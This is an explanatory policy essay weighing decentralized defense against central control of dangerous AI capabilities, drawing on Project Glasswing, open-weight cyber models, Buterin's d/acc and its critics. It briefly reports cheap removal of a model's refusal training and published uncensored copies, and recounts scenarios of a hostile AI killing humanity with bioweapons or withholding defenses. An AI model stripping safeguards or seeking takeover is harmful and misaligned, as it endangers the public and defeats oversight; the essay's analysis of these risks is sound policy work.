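# Can decentralized defense replace central control of dangerous AI capabilities?

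## What would it mean to replace control of AI with better defenses?

Advanced AI models can help people do things that are both useful and dangerous, such as finding weaknesses in software or designing a virus. One strategy against misuse is central control, in which one or a few authorities decide who may build, hold or use a dangerous capability. Another is decentralized defense, in which many separate actors protect themselves and one another on the assumption that the capability will spread, and no authority decides who may have it. Its best-known form is d/acc (decentralized, defensive acceleration), a program of Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for speeding up technologies that favor defense and do not give central authorities more power.

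### One model and two responses

Software security offers the clearest case so far. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at attacking programs. Many models can find vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an intruder could use. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's testers were most concerned that Mythos Preview could also write exploits, which are working code that uses those flaws, and join them into complete attacks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes a flaw the model found that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and would have let an attacker remotely crash computers running the OpenBSD operating system.

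Anthropic tried both to keep such a model away from attackers and to help repair the software before attackers had anything similar. Its *Project Glasswing* gave access to launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, but not to the general public. In June, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

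In a late May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Repairs were slower where volunteers had to make them. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. This was partly because the customary 90 days for a fix had not yet passed. But some maintainers also had too little time to design patches and asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

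Observers disagree about how far Mythos Preview stood above other models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports skeptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cybersecurity tests, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it. If the skeptics are right, the restriction gained less time than Anthropic supposed, because the capability was less scarce to begin with.

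The capability spread in any case. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 and soon afterwards let anyone download it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, found that this model too could build complete exploits without human help. Crosley, in *Project Glasswing*, relays the study's main comparison. On a test made of known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic sells a competing product, which is a reason to discount its alarm somewhat. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then, though well below the best American models of the time.

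### Why nobody can recall a released model

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Most frontier models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls and users send requests to those computers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify.

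Developers of closed models can watch for misuse, repair their safeguards, ban users and withdraw a model altogether. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options on releasing the weights, because copies then sit on private machines that no one monitors. Released models keep some protection, chiefly training to refuse harmful requests, but that training is cheap to undo. Anthropic's team had never removed a model's refusals before, and by Crosley's account it removed GLM-5.3's with about $4,400 worth of computing. Within days of the model's release, other people had published copies with the refusals removed. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used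 the model after release.

Open release has benefits, including some for defense. The same Axios story reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards on American frontier models blocked the work.

### The instruments on each side

Central control limits the supply of a capability. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialized chips that few companies can make, so a government can ban their export to try to hold back laboratories abroad. This is a form of nonproliferation, which means policy to stop a capability from spreading to new actors. Pukar Hamal, head of the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June 2026 that China lacked the most advanced chips and the data for a competitive frontier model. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 appeared two months later. A laboratory that is short of chips may stay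 behind the frontier and still be able to develop a dangerous capability.

Other instruments apply once a model exists. Developers can guard the weights against theft and leaks, but this is hard. Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after the company made it available to researchers on request, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). A government can also introduce licensing, which requires official permission to train, release or use a model. The United States came close to this in June 2026. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that, after a blackout of about two weeks, the Commerce Secretary notified Anthropic that it could restore its newer Mythos 5 model to roughly 100 vetted American organizations. Developers can also offer monitored access, where they run the model themselves, check who its users are and watch what they do. OpenAI and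 Anthropic both require organizations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting software, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Decentralized defense protects the targets of attacks, and it works the same way whoever the attacker is. Software makers repair flaws, and users install the repairs. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, makes a stolen password useless by itself. Organizations keep logs of activity on their networks to detect intruders locally. Anthropic recommends the last two partly because neither depends on any single patch arriving in time. Similarly, filters and ventilation protect against airborne disease by removing infectious particles from indoor air, whether the virus is natural or engineered. These measures are all hardening, which means making a target more difficult to harm. Backups provide resilience,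 the ability to absorb an attack, limit the damage and recover. For example, a hospital with clean copies of its records can restore them without paying a ransom.

Buterin sketches how such measures might combine in a 2042 outbreak. Filtered air has already slowed the virus. Pocket testers detect it in a room or in a single breath, and about 60 percent of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive. Each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. The numbers are assumed, so the scenario helps show what people would have to do but isn't evidence that the strategy would work.

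### Where each instrument acts

Bernardi and colleagues describe a causal chain that helps place these measures. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it harmfully, and that use causes an initial harm and then a wider impact. A policy can intervene just before any of these steps. The table applies the chain to an AI-assisted attack on a hospital.

| Step | In the hospital case | Measures that act just before it |
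|---|---|---|
| Development | A laboratory trains a model that can write exploits | Chip export controls, licenses for training |
| Diffusion | Criminals obtain the model | Secure weights, licenses for release, monitored access |
| Use | They direct it at the hospital's network | Threat of prosecution, limits on public staff details |
| Initial harm | They get in and lock the patient records | Patched software, authentication, local detection |
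| Impact | Treatment stops and patients suffer | Backups, spare systems, rehearsed repair plans |

Bernardi and colleagues call measures that act before the first two steps capability-modifying. They call the rest adaptation, which reduces harm without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. They divide adaptation into avoidance (fewer harmful uses), defense (fewer harmful uses that succeed) and remedy (less damage from those that do). Cleaning the air to protect people from a pathogen counts as defense, because it acts after the pathogen is released and before it infects them.

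They think capability-modifying measures are not enough on their own, for several reasons. Training gets cheaper. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, so regulators would have to oversee ever smaller developers. Safeguards also fail or get removed. And restrictions can block good uses along with bad ones. Removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a bioterrorist, but also students and the scientists who fight disease.

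Bernardi and colleagues still present adaptation as a complement to control rather than a replacement for it. They say that their examples illustrate the framework and do not judge the merits of particular measures. The chain is therefore useful for finding possible substitutes, but not for determining whether a given substitute is strong enough.

### Control versus defense, central versus decentralized

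The chain also doesn't specify who should act. The threat of prosecution comes fairly late in it, as a form of adaptation, yet it depends on the state. Whether a measure restricts a capability or protects a target is a separate question from how many independent actors decide, though people often speak as if control were always central and defense always dispersed. There are real examples of each combination.

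Control is central when one authority decides which organizations can use a model, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5. Control can also be decentralized, with each developer setting limits on its own model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. The same measure can shift from one kind of control to the other. While very few companies had a model like Mythos Preview, Anthropic's choice of partners nearly determined who had the capability at all. After Z.ai released its weights, Anthropic was deciding only who could use its own product.

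Defense can also be centralized. A government that mandates vaccination makes a decision for everyone, even though it takes no dangerous capability away from anyone. Buterin counts Covid vaccine mandates among the harms of centralization because of the political backlash they caused. In decentralized defense, people and organizations choose their own protections, as when a building owner installs air filters or a hospital keeps its own backups. Project Glasswing doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because a single company chose who would get the tool and dozens of organizations then used it to repair their own code.

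So an argument against central authority does not by itself support replacing control with defense, because decentralized control might avoid the same problems. Evidence that defenses work also does not show that they work without a central authority.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that defense can replace control has stronger and weaker versions. Under full replacement, good enough defenses would make restrictions on AI capabilities unnecessary for every kind of misuse, so a single threat that defenses cannot handle would refute it. Under partial replacement, defenses would suffice for some threats, perhaps most cybercrime, while others would still require control. Anyone who defends this version needs a way to tell in advance which threats require control. The hardest to sort will be single-failure catastrophes, where one successful attack causes unacceptable and irreversible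 harm.

Replacement after a delay still requires control at first. Restrictions hold a new capability back while defenders prepare, then lapse or stop mattering. Project Glasswing followed this logic. When it began, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. AISI likewise treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, and put it at four to seven months in cybersecurity. The success of this version depends on whether defenders finish their work before the delay runs out. The 75 patches for 530 reported flaws are an early and incomplete measure of their progress, but not an encouraging one.

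### What a substitute has to achieve

To replace control, defenses would have to leave society with a comparable level of risk, at an acceptable cost to liberty. A rough formula makes the first condition clearer. Let N be the number of groups that hold a capability and would misuse it, a the number of attacks each attempts in a year, p the chance that an attack succeeds, and L the average loss when it does. The expected yearly harm is then

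H = N × a × p × L.

Control mostly lowers N, while the adaptation measures in the table lower a, p and L. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lifting a restriction raises N from 50 to 5,000. Defenses must then cut the product of the other three terms to a hundredth of its former value to keep the result unchanged. The formula is crude in at least two ways. First, its terms are not independent. A release that helps attackers also helps defenders, as in the Hugging Face case, so p may fall as N rises. Second, an average does not distinguish many small losses from one that nobody could recover from.

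Comparable risk does not mean zero risk. Controls leak, so the right comparison is with control as governments and companies would actually run it.

The loss of liberty is harder to measure, and it varies a good deal within each strategy. At the extreme of control, Buterin cites a hypothetical in which everyone wears a device that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. If milder rules proved too weak, he would accept a much narrower form of control, in which the world's available computing power could be cut by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two by restricting industrial hardware but not consumers' laptops. Defenses can intrude as well. Bernardi and colleagues mention social media platforms that would require people to prove they are human before opening an account, and a network of air testers could reveal where people have been and whether they are ill. Buterin's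 2042 city avoids this only because its devices share their readings under cryptographic protection, which someone would have to build and others would have to trust.

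## Who argues that defenses can do the job, and who disagrees?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom came up with the hypothetical device that records everyone at all times. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a general reason to doubt that defenses will be enough. Buterin has argued against the conclusion people usually draw from the paper.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or gray, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His main example is a world where anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Cities could not last long in such a world, because among millions of people at least a few would do it.

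His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition is roughly the present one, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, and no body can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

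Bostrom considers four responses. He sees limited promise in restricting technological development or in changing people's motives so that almost nobody wants to do such harm. The other two are extremely effective preventive policing, which the recording device illustrates, and effective global governance. He argues that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim it is true.

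The argument holds only if people fail to develop an adequate defense against some technology in time. If people could cheaply shield cities from homemade nuclear bombs, those bombs would not be a black ball. So whether an AI-assisted virus is a black ball depends partly on whether people choose to invest in air filters, tests and vaccines.

### Buterin on the danger from the center

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) first objects to a strong central authority on political grounds. Rulers used to have limited attention and reach, so opponents of a bad government always had somewhere to regroup. Buterin fears that AI will remove this limit. With modern surveillance and AI to interpret it, even a five-person board might keep control of a whole country, and robot armies would have no soldiers who could refuse an order. An authority able to prevent every dangerous use of technology would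 have much the same powers.

In *d/acc* he adds that central authorities are often the source of risk. He writes that research funded by several major governments may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He also argues that when attacking is easier than defending, people face a constant risk of catastrophe until someone sets himself up as their protector and stays in charge permanently. Defensive technology would then protect freedom as well as lives, because people who can protect themselves have less need of a ruler.

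The examples show that central authorities make large mistakes, but not that having no central authority would have gone better. The origin of Covid is disputed, but if the virus came from a laboratory, tighter restrictions on that laboratory's research might have prevented the pandemic.

Buterin (2026) applies the same suspicion to companies. *Contra Scott on SURA* rejects a plan in which safety-minded laboratories build the most powerful AI as fast as they can, then use their lead to make it safe. He thinks this is in practice the same as an openly domineering race for supremacy, though he claims only medium confidence in his view.

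### Armor for the sheep

Buterin's second objection is that defenders can do far more than pessimists suppose. He developed it in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030 by releasing a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons. Buterin complains that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings.

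He suggests that better air might cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, prompt warning and quarantine by 3, and a modest strengthening of the immune system by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, within the range of 10 to 20 that he says would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 brings this to one or slightly less, which is barely enough, while dividing by 10 leaves the disease spreading. The factors are also guesses, and multiplying them assumes that no measure weakens another.

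Buterin does not expect people to come through such an attack unharmed, but he argues that an AI already in a powerful position would hesitate to launch one that might partly fail. This argument seems much less reassuring about human misuse, because a small group that wants mass death has no such position to lose and may be satisfied with partial success.

He is more optimistic about cybersecurity, where he expects defense to eventually have a strong advantage. If good bug-finding AI is openly available, software makers can run it on their own code and fix the flaws before release. He accepts that in the short term, an attacker with sole access to such a tool would find many bugs. He therefore considers wide access to AI necessary for defense, and sees the greatest danger in one actor getting far ahead. However, Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks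 Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, reports Buterin's later warning that AI could weaken the cryptography behind digital assets and private communications. If the mathematics behind that cryptography fails, even bug-free code that relies on it gives little protection.

Buterin summarizes his policy as more "armor the sheep" and less "hunt down all the wolves." Hunting wolves means having a dominant power watch everyone and stop threats before they emerge. He thinks this cannot work among rival states, because each would see the others' policing as a threat. A powerful AI could also take over a top-down defense system and use it to attack. He asks for a larger share of effort to go into defenses, but does not claim that defenses are enough.

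### Murderers and body armor

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that defenses are better when there is a choice, but says that sometimes there is none. He points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because it would not be feasible to give everyone body armor good enough to make killing impossible. He wants to decide case by case.

The comparison shows that armor is not always enough, but it gives weaker support for controlling AI capabilities. Police mostly catch murderers after the fact, and society survives each murder. Arresting someone who had released an engineered virus would come too late, so police would have to act beforehand, which requires something closer to Bostrom's preventive policing. Catching murderers also does not usually involve restricting access to kitchen knives, so it is more like prosecuting people who misuse AI than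 licensing the AI.

Kokotajlo's other objections concern timing and who builds the defenses. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of the scenario, and predicted that in that version the tools meant to resist Consensus-1 would arrive after it could already undermine their makers. He fears that defenders six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, replied that both defenses and an AI takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so six months might not matter much.

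Abram Demski also argued that if the best AIs are all hostile and allied with each other, people would depend on them for defensive technology, which they could withhold or build badly. This is a serious problem for Buterin's answer to a hostile superintelligence, but it applies much less to misuse by people. A criminal who uses one model to attack a hospital does not control the models that the hospital's suppliers use to repair their software.

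Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that hostility to open-source AI carries risks and that building one dominant AI is not the only path. But he prefers international regulation of AI development, because he thinks that with advanced AI, attack generally beats defense.

### Defenses that nobody builds in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, raised a more practical doubt in Kokotajlo's discussion thread. He said he had not read Buterin's piece and was addressing the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. Some people have developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked where the AI is that can talk them out of it and why nobody built it beforehand. He added that even Covid did not lead governments to shut down the research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively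 in defenses before the next disaster.

In his 2023 essay, Buterin argues that one generation of technology often causes a problem and the next fixes it, citing air pollution and the ozone layer. In both cases people repaired damage that had already happened, so the pattern is encouraging only if the first failure leaves enough time and people to make the repair.

He agrees that defenses will not appear by themselves, and says that maximizing profit will not automatically lead to the right technologies. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol. Project Glasswing is a partial counterexample to Yudkowsky's argument, since defenders got the tool before the public did. But software companies had a direct interest in repairing their own products, and volunteer maintainers still fell behind. Yudkowsky's Covid example also counts against central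 control, because governments failed to stop the research.

### Buterin's exceptions

Critics of Buterin's 2023 essay argued that if superintelligence is only a few years away, speeding up defenses will not be enough, and someone must also slow the dangerous work. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism, and in *d/acc* he answers it with two forms of regulation.

His first choice is liability, which lets people harmed by AI sue those responsible. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also accept liability for companies that offer AI as a service and for developers. His most unusual proposal is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A laboratory or data center would then have a financial reason to secure its machines against any attacker.

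Liability fits decentralized defense fairly well because it needs courts but no authority that decides in advance who may have a model. It has gaps, some of which Buterin acknowledges. It does not cover militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Damages also deter only people who expect to survive and have something to lose. A developer facing very large claims might keep its weights closed, which is one reason he wants liability to fall as close to the user as possible.

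If liability proved too weak, Buterin would turn to his temporary cut of 90 to 99 percent in the world's computing power, a "soft pause" held ready for a critical moment. Governments could require owners to register AI hardware and verify its location. He also sketches a more automatic method:

- Manufacturers put a trusted chip in industrial-scale AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
- Each week the hardware needs fresh signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. All three must sign.
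- The signatures are the same for every machine, so the bodies cannot keep one country's computers running without keeping everyone's running.
- If any of the three withholds its signature, the hardware stops when the week's authorization runs out.

Random inspections would check that manufacturers had complied. Buterin thinks the mechanism would do developers little harm until someone used it, and that its all-or-nothing design would make it hard for armies to exempt themselves. He prefers to regulate hardware because other measures quickly become outdated. For example, a California bill, SB-1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million.

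The soft pause is central control on a very large scale. It avoids the abuse Buterin fears most, in which one side keeps a technology and denies it to others, because the three bodies could only stop everyone at once. But it keeps other dangers of central control. Any one body could stop most of the world's AI computing for a bad reason, or all three could give in to political pressure and keep signing when they should stop. A pause would also do little about a dangerous model that people can already run on hardware outside the scheme.

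Buterin concedes that defense can't fully replace control, at least during a dangerous transition. He calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. They are meant to give people time to build lasting defenses that would eventually replace control, with the pause available for emergencies until then.

Buterin may have lost some faith in slowing AI. In July 2025 he still favored slowing superintelligence, probably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Dobler (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, reports that he now considers slowing AI hopeless. Yet EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) still lists international oversight among his proposals, alongside open models and distributed defenses. If a pause is out of reach, his strategy depends much more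 on defenses being ready in time.

### Kapoor and Narayanan on the single chokepoint

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor a similar policy, though they don't expect superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nonproliferation cannot hold for long. Like Bernardi and colleagues, they point to falling training costs, but also to how widespread the knowledge needed to build capable models already is. They warn that a single leak or technical advance would leave a society that had relied on restrictions badly exposed. They also hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

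In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast control at a single chokepoint with resilience, which spreads defenses across society. Supporters of control, including Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, often compare dangerous AI to nuclear weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that nuclear controls were enormously costly and worked as well as they did because bombs need enriched uranium, while AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. For cybersecurity, they point to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no human can match. Anyone can download them, but defenders used them more effectively than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems.

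Spreading defenses helps most when an attacker has to get through several in turn, and less when the attacker can pick the worst-protected hospital out of thousands or when the hospitals all run the same flawed program. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly warn that a flaw in one widely used AI model would affect every application built on it.

Their biological defenses also rely on chokepoints. They recommend screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking access to dangerous materials, measures that restrict what people can obtain and work best when there are few suppliers. So in biology they disagree with supporters of nonproliferation largely about where to put the control, and they would put it on physical materials rather than on models. Laboratory reagents are harder to copy than files, which is a good reason to control materials instead of models but not a reason to do without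 control. They argued in 2025 that whatever works against existing bioterrorism will also work against AI-assisted bioterrorism, which is true only if the same defenses can cope with more attackers.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders more time. They think defenders would gain a few months at most, a period the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer. They also admit that attackers had a large advantage for a while in the early days of the internet, when 15-year-olds brought down leading e-commerce sites. And they doubt the US government can carry out their program, since it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while restricting a few companies requires only an executive order.

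### Zuckerberg's balance of power

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argues that safety rests on a balance of power. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, he writes, so the safest course is to give everyone superintelligence. In his example, if only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, that person could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, he argues, all systems would become more secure than they are today, because the AI would help to harden and update them.

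The thought experiment compares only two extremes, universal access and a monopoly, and Project Glasswing fell between them. Even if universal access is better than a monopoly, it may not be better than giving defenders a head start. Zuckerberg's second case also depends on everyone using the AI to repair their systems, since an attacker needs only one system whose owner has not done so.

His own proposals would deliberately give defenders more power than attackers. He wants laboratories to give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, along with engineers, so that it has a head start on repairing critical systems. He also supports export controls on chips because they slow foreign laboratories. He expects defenders generally to have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models.

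Zuckerberg treats biology somewhat differently. He expects that giving people scientific capabilities will advance science and so reduce the risk of harm in the long run, but he accepts some limits. He says AI laboratories should continue to reduce biological and chemical risks in their models, and governments should limit the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge. He also wants regulators to approve new treatments faster. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers within hours, but no one can update human bodies that way. His case for universal access is therefore weaker in biology, where the protection he expects would come more slowly and the potential harm may be greatest.

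### Harms that allow no second try

Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* (2026), objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of," such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack. He also notes that the proposals closely match Meta's commercial interests. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of Meta's competitors.

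Newton's objection is strongest against one passage on biology, where Zuckerberg says that misuse has rarely been a serious problem and that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. The first harmful example could be a catastrophe, and the more people who can attempt an attack, the more likely one of them is to succeed. But Newton overstates his case somewhat, because limits on dangerous materials would take effect before any attack, and faster approval of treatments could reduce the deaths from one.

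The other defenders have better answers. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to tighten controls on the physical steps needed to make a biological weapon, without waiting for evidence of AI-assisted attacks. Buterin favors air filters and ventilation that run all the time, so they would slow a new virus before anyone knew it existed. Both require people to pay for protection against something that has not yet happened, and Yudkowsky says people rarely do that.

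## How long can access controls keep a dangerous AI capability scarce?

The world's need for decentralized defense depends partly on how long central control can keep a dangerous capability scarce. If governments could do that for decades, few people would choose to rely on air filters and software patches instead. But if control lasts only months, people will need those defenses whatever they think of control.

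### Three pillars of nonproliferation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to keep the most dangerous AI away from "rogue actors," meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Their plan combines compute security, information security and safeguards on the models.

Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are. Sellers would need a license that names the chips and the buyer, owners would report resales and moves, and inspectors would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations. A chip can also establish its own position to within tens to hundreds of kilometers by timing signals from several landmarks, and it could switch itself off if it were in the wrong country.

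Information security protects model weights and research ideas from thieves and leakers. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept security that stops terrorists and insiders but not a superpower's spies. They argue that keeping out those spies could take years and would mean losing many researchers, since a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They also propose an international agreement not to release the weights of any model as skilled as an expert virologist.

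Developers safeguard models that the public can use by training them to refuse dangerous requests, filtering questions and answers, and checking who their customers are. These checks let a virologist at a known laboratory get help that an anonymous account cannot. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, some systems have resisted tens of thousands of attempts to get around such safeguards before one succeeded.

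Most of these safeguards work only while the developer holds the weights, so they depend on information security. Because the plan accepts that a superpower might steal American models, it also needs China to keep dangerous models closed. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to do this out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia contain its unsecured uranium and chemical weapons because stray material threatened everyone. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is evidence against this expectation in cybersecurity, but Beijing might react differently to a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

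### Where chips resemble uranium

Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in that few facilities can produce either and inspectors can count both. Hendrycks and colleagues add that more of either gives a stronger result. For chips, they cite a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner thinks the comparison breaks down over time. She distinguishes two policy targets. A frontier target is whatever the most capable systems are at a given moment. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of skill, such as enough to help a novice make smallpox in a garage. Reaching the frontier costs more every year, but matching a given level of skill costs less. Misuse is a fixed-capability problem, because a terrorist who has enough help doesn't need the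 best model.

Toner illustrates how this affects controls by imagining that bomb-makers need less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation showing that more computing power makes a better model. But a given level of skill could still need far less computing power next year, so the correlation doesn't establish how long access controls can keep a capability scarce. Someone who has made one nuclear bomb must enrich more uranium for the next, whereas anyone with a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing. Chip controls can therefore limit who trains a model more than who runs it.

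### How fast the price of a capability falls

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a single scale and used it to estimate algorithmic efficiency, which is how much computing a developer saves by using better methods. They put the gain at about sixfold a year. If a training run costs $100 million today and only the methods improve, the price of the same capability after t years is

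C(t) = $100 million / 6^t.

The price falls to about $16.7 million after one year, $2.8 million after two and $460,000 after three. Only large companies and governments can easily pay the first price, but a small firm or a rich criminal group could pay the last.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long chip controls delay a rival. If a control leaves the rival with 1/k of the computing power it would otherwise have had, the rival must wait ln k / ln 6 years for better methods to make up the difference. A tenfold shortage delays it by about 15 months, and a twofold shortage by less than five months.

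These figures depend on the sixfold rate. In the GPT-3 example from Bernardi and colleagues, the price fell to a tenth after two years, which implies a fall of only about threefold a year. At that rate, the run would still cost roughly $3 million after three years. The calculation also omits salaries, data and failed experiments, and it assumes that newcomers learn the better methods, which leading laboratories try to keep secret. But it ignores cheaper chips, which would lower the cost. Someone who downloads a finished model also pays none of the training cost, so the wait may end much sooner than the formula suggests.

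### How far behind open-weight models are

Evaluators measure the capability lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches and counting the time between the two. AISI did this for hacking in July 2026 with two kinds of test.

One test was a set of 70 short tasks, including finding flaws in websites and breaking cryptography. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the eight hardest call for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind the best closed models.

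The other test used simulated company networks. In one of them, called "The Last Ones," an attack takes 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Together, the two tests give the overall range of four to seven months. In earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

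The open models were also cheaper to run. An attempt at the network using 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost about $85 with the matching Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, so its cost is not directly comparable. But on short tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

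AISI warns that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that it had fewer networks than short tasks, so it considers the network evidence weaker. It made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance and probably underestimated them slightly. The closed models that the open models matched came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI could not say whether open models would make similar jumps.

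Claude Mythos 5 is Anthropic's restricted model from June. About five months later, in November, the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new networks with stronger security. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concludes that the lag between restricted and open-weight models has "broadly held."

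Other measurements give lags of between two months and a year:

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, simulated networks | Almost 7 months for the best open model |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, index of several tests | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average from January to May | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
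| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability, best open model | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | General capability on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |

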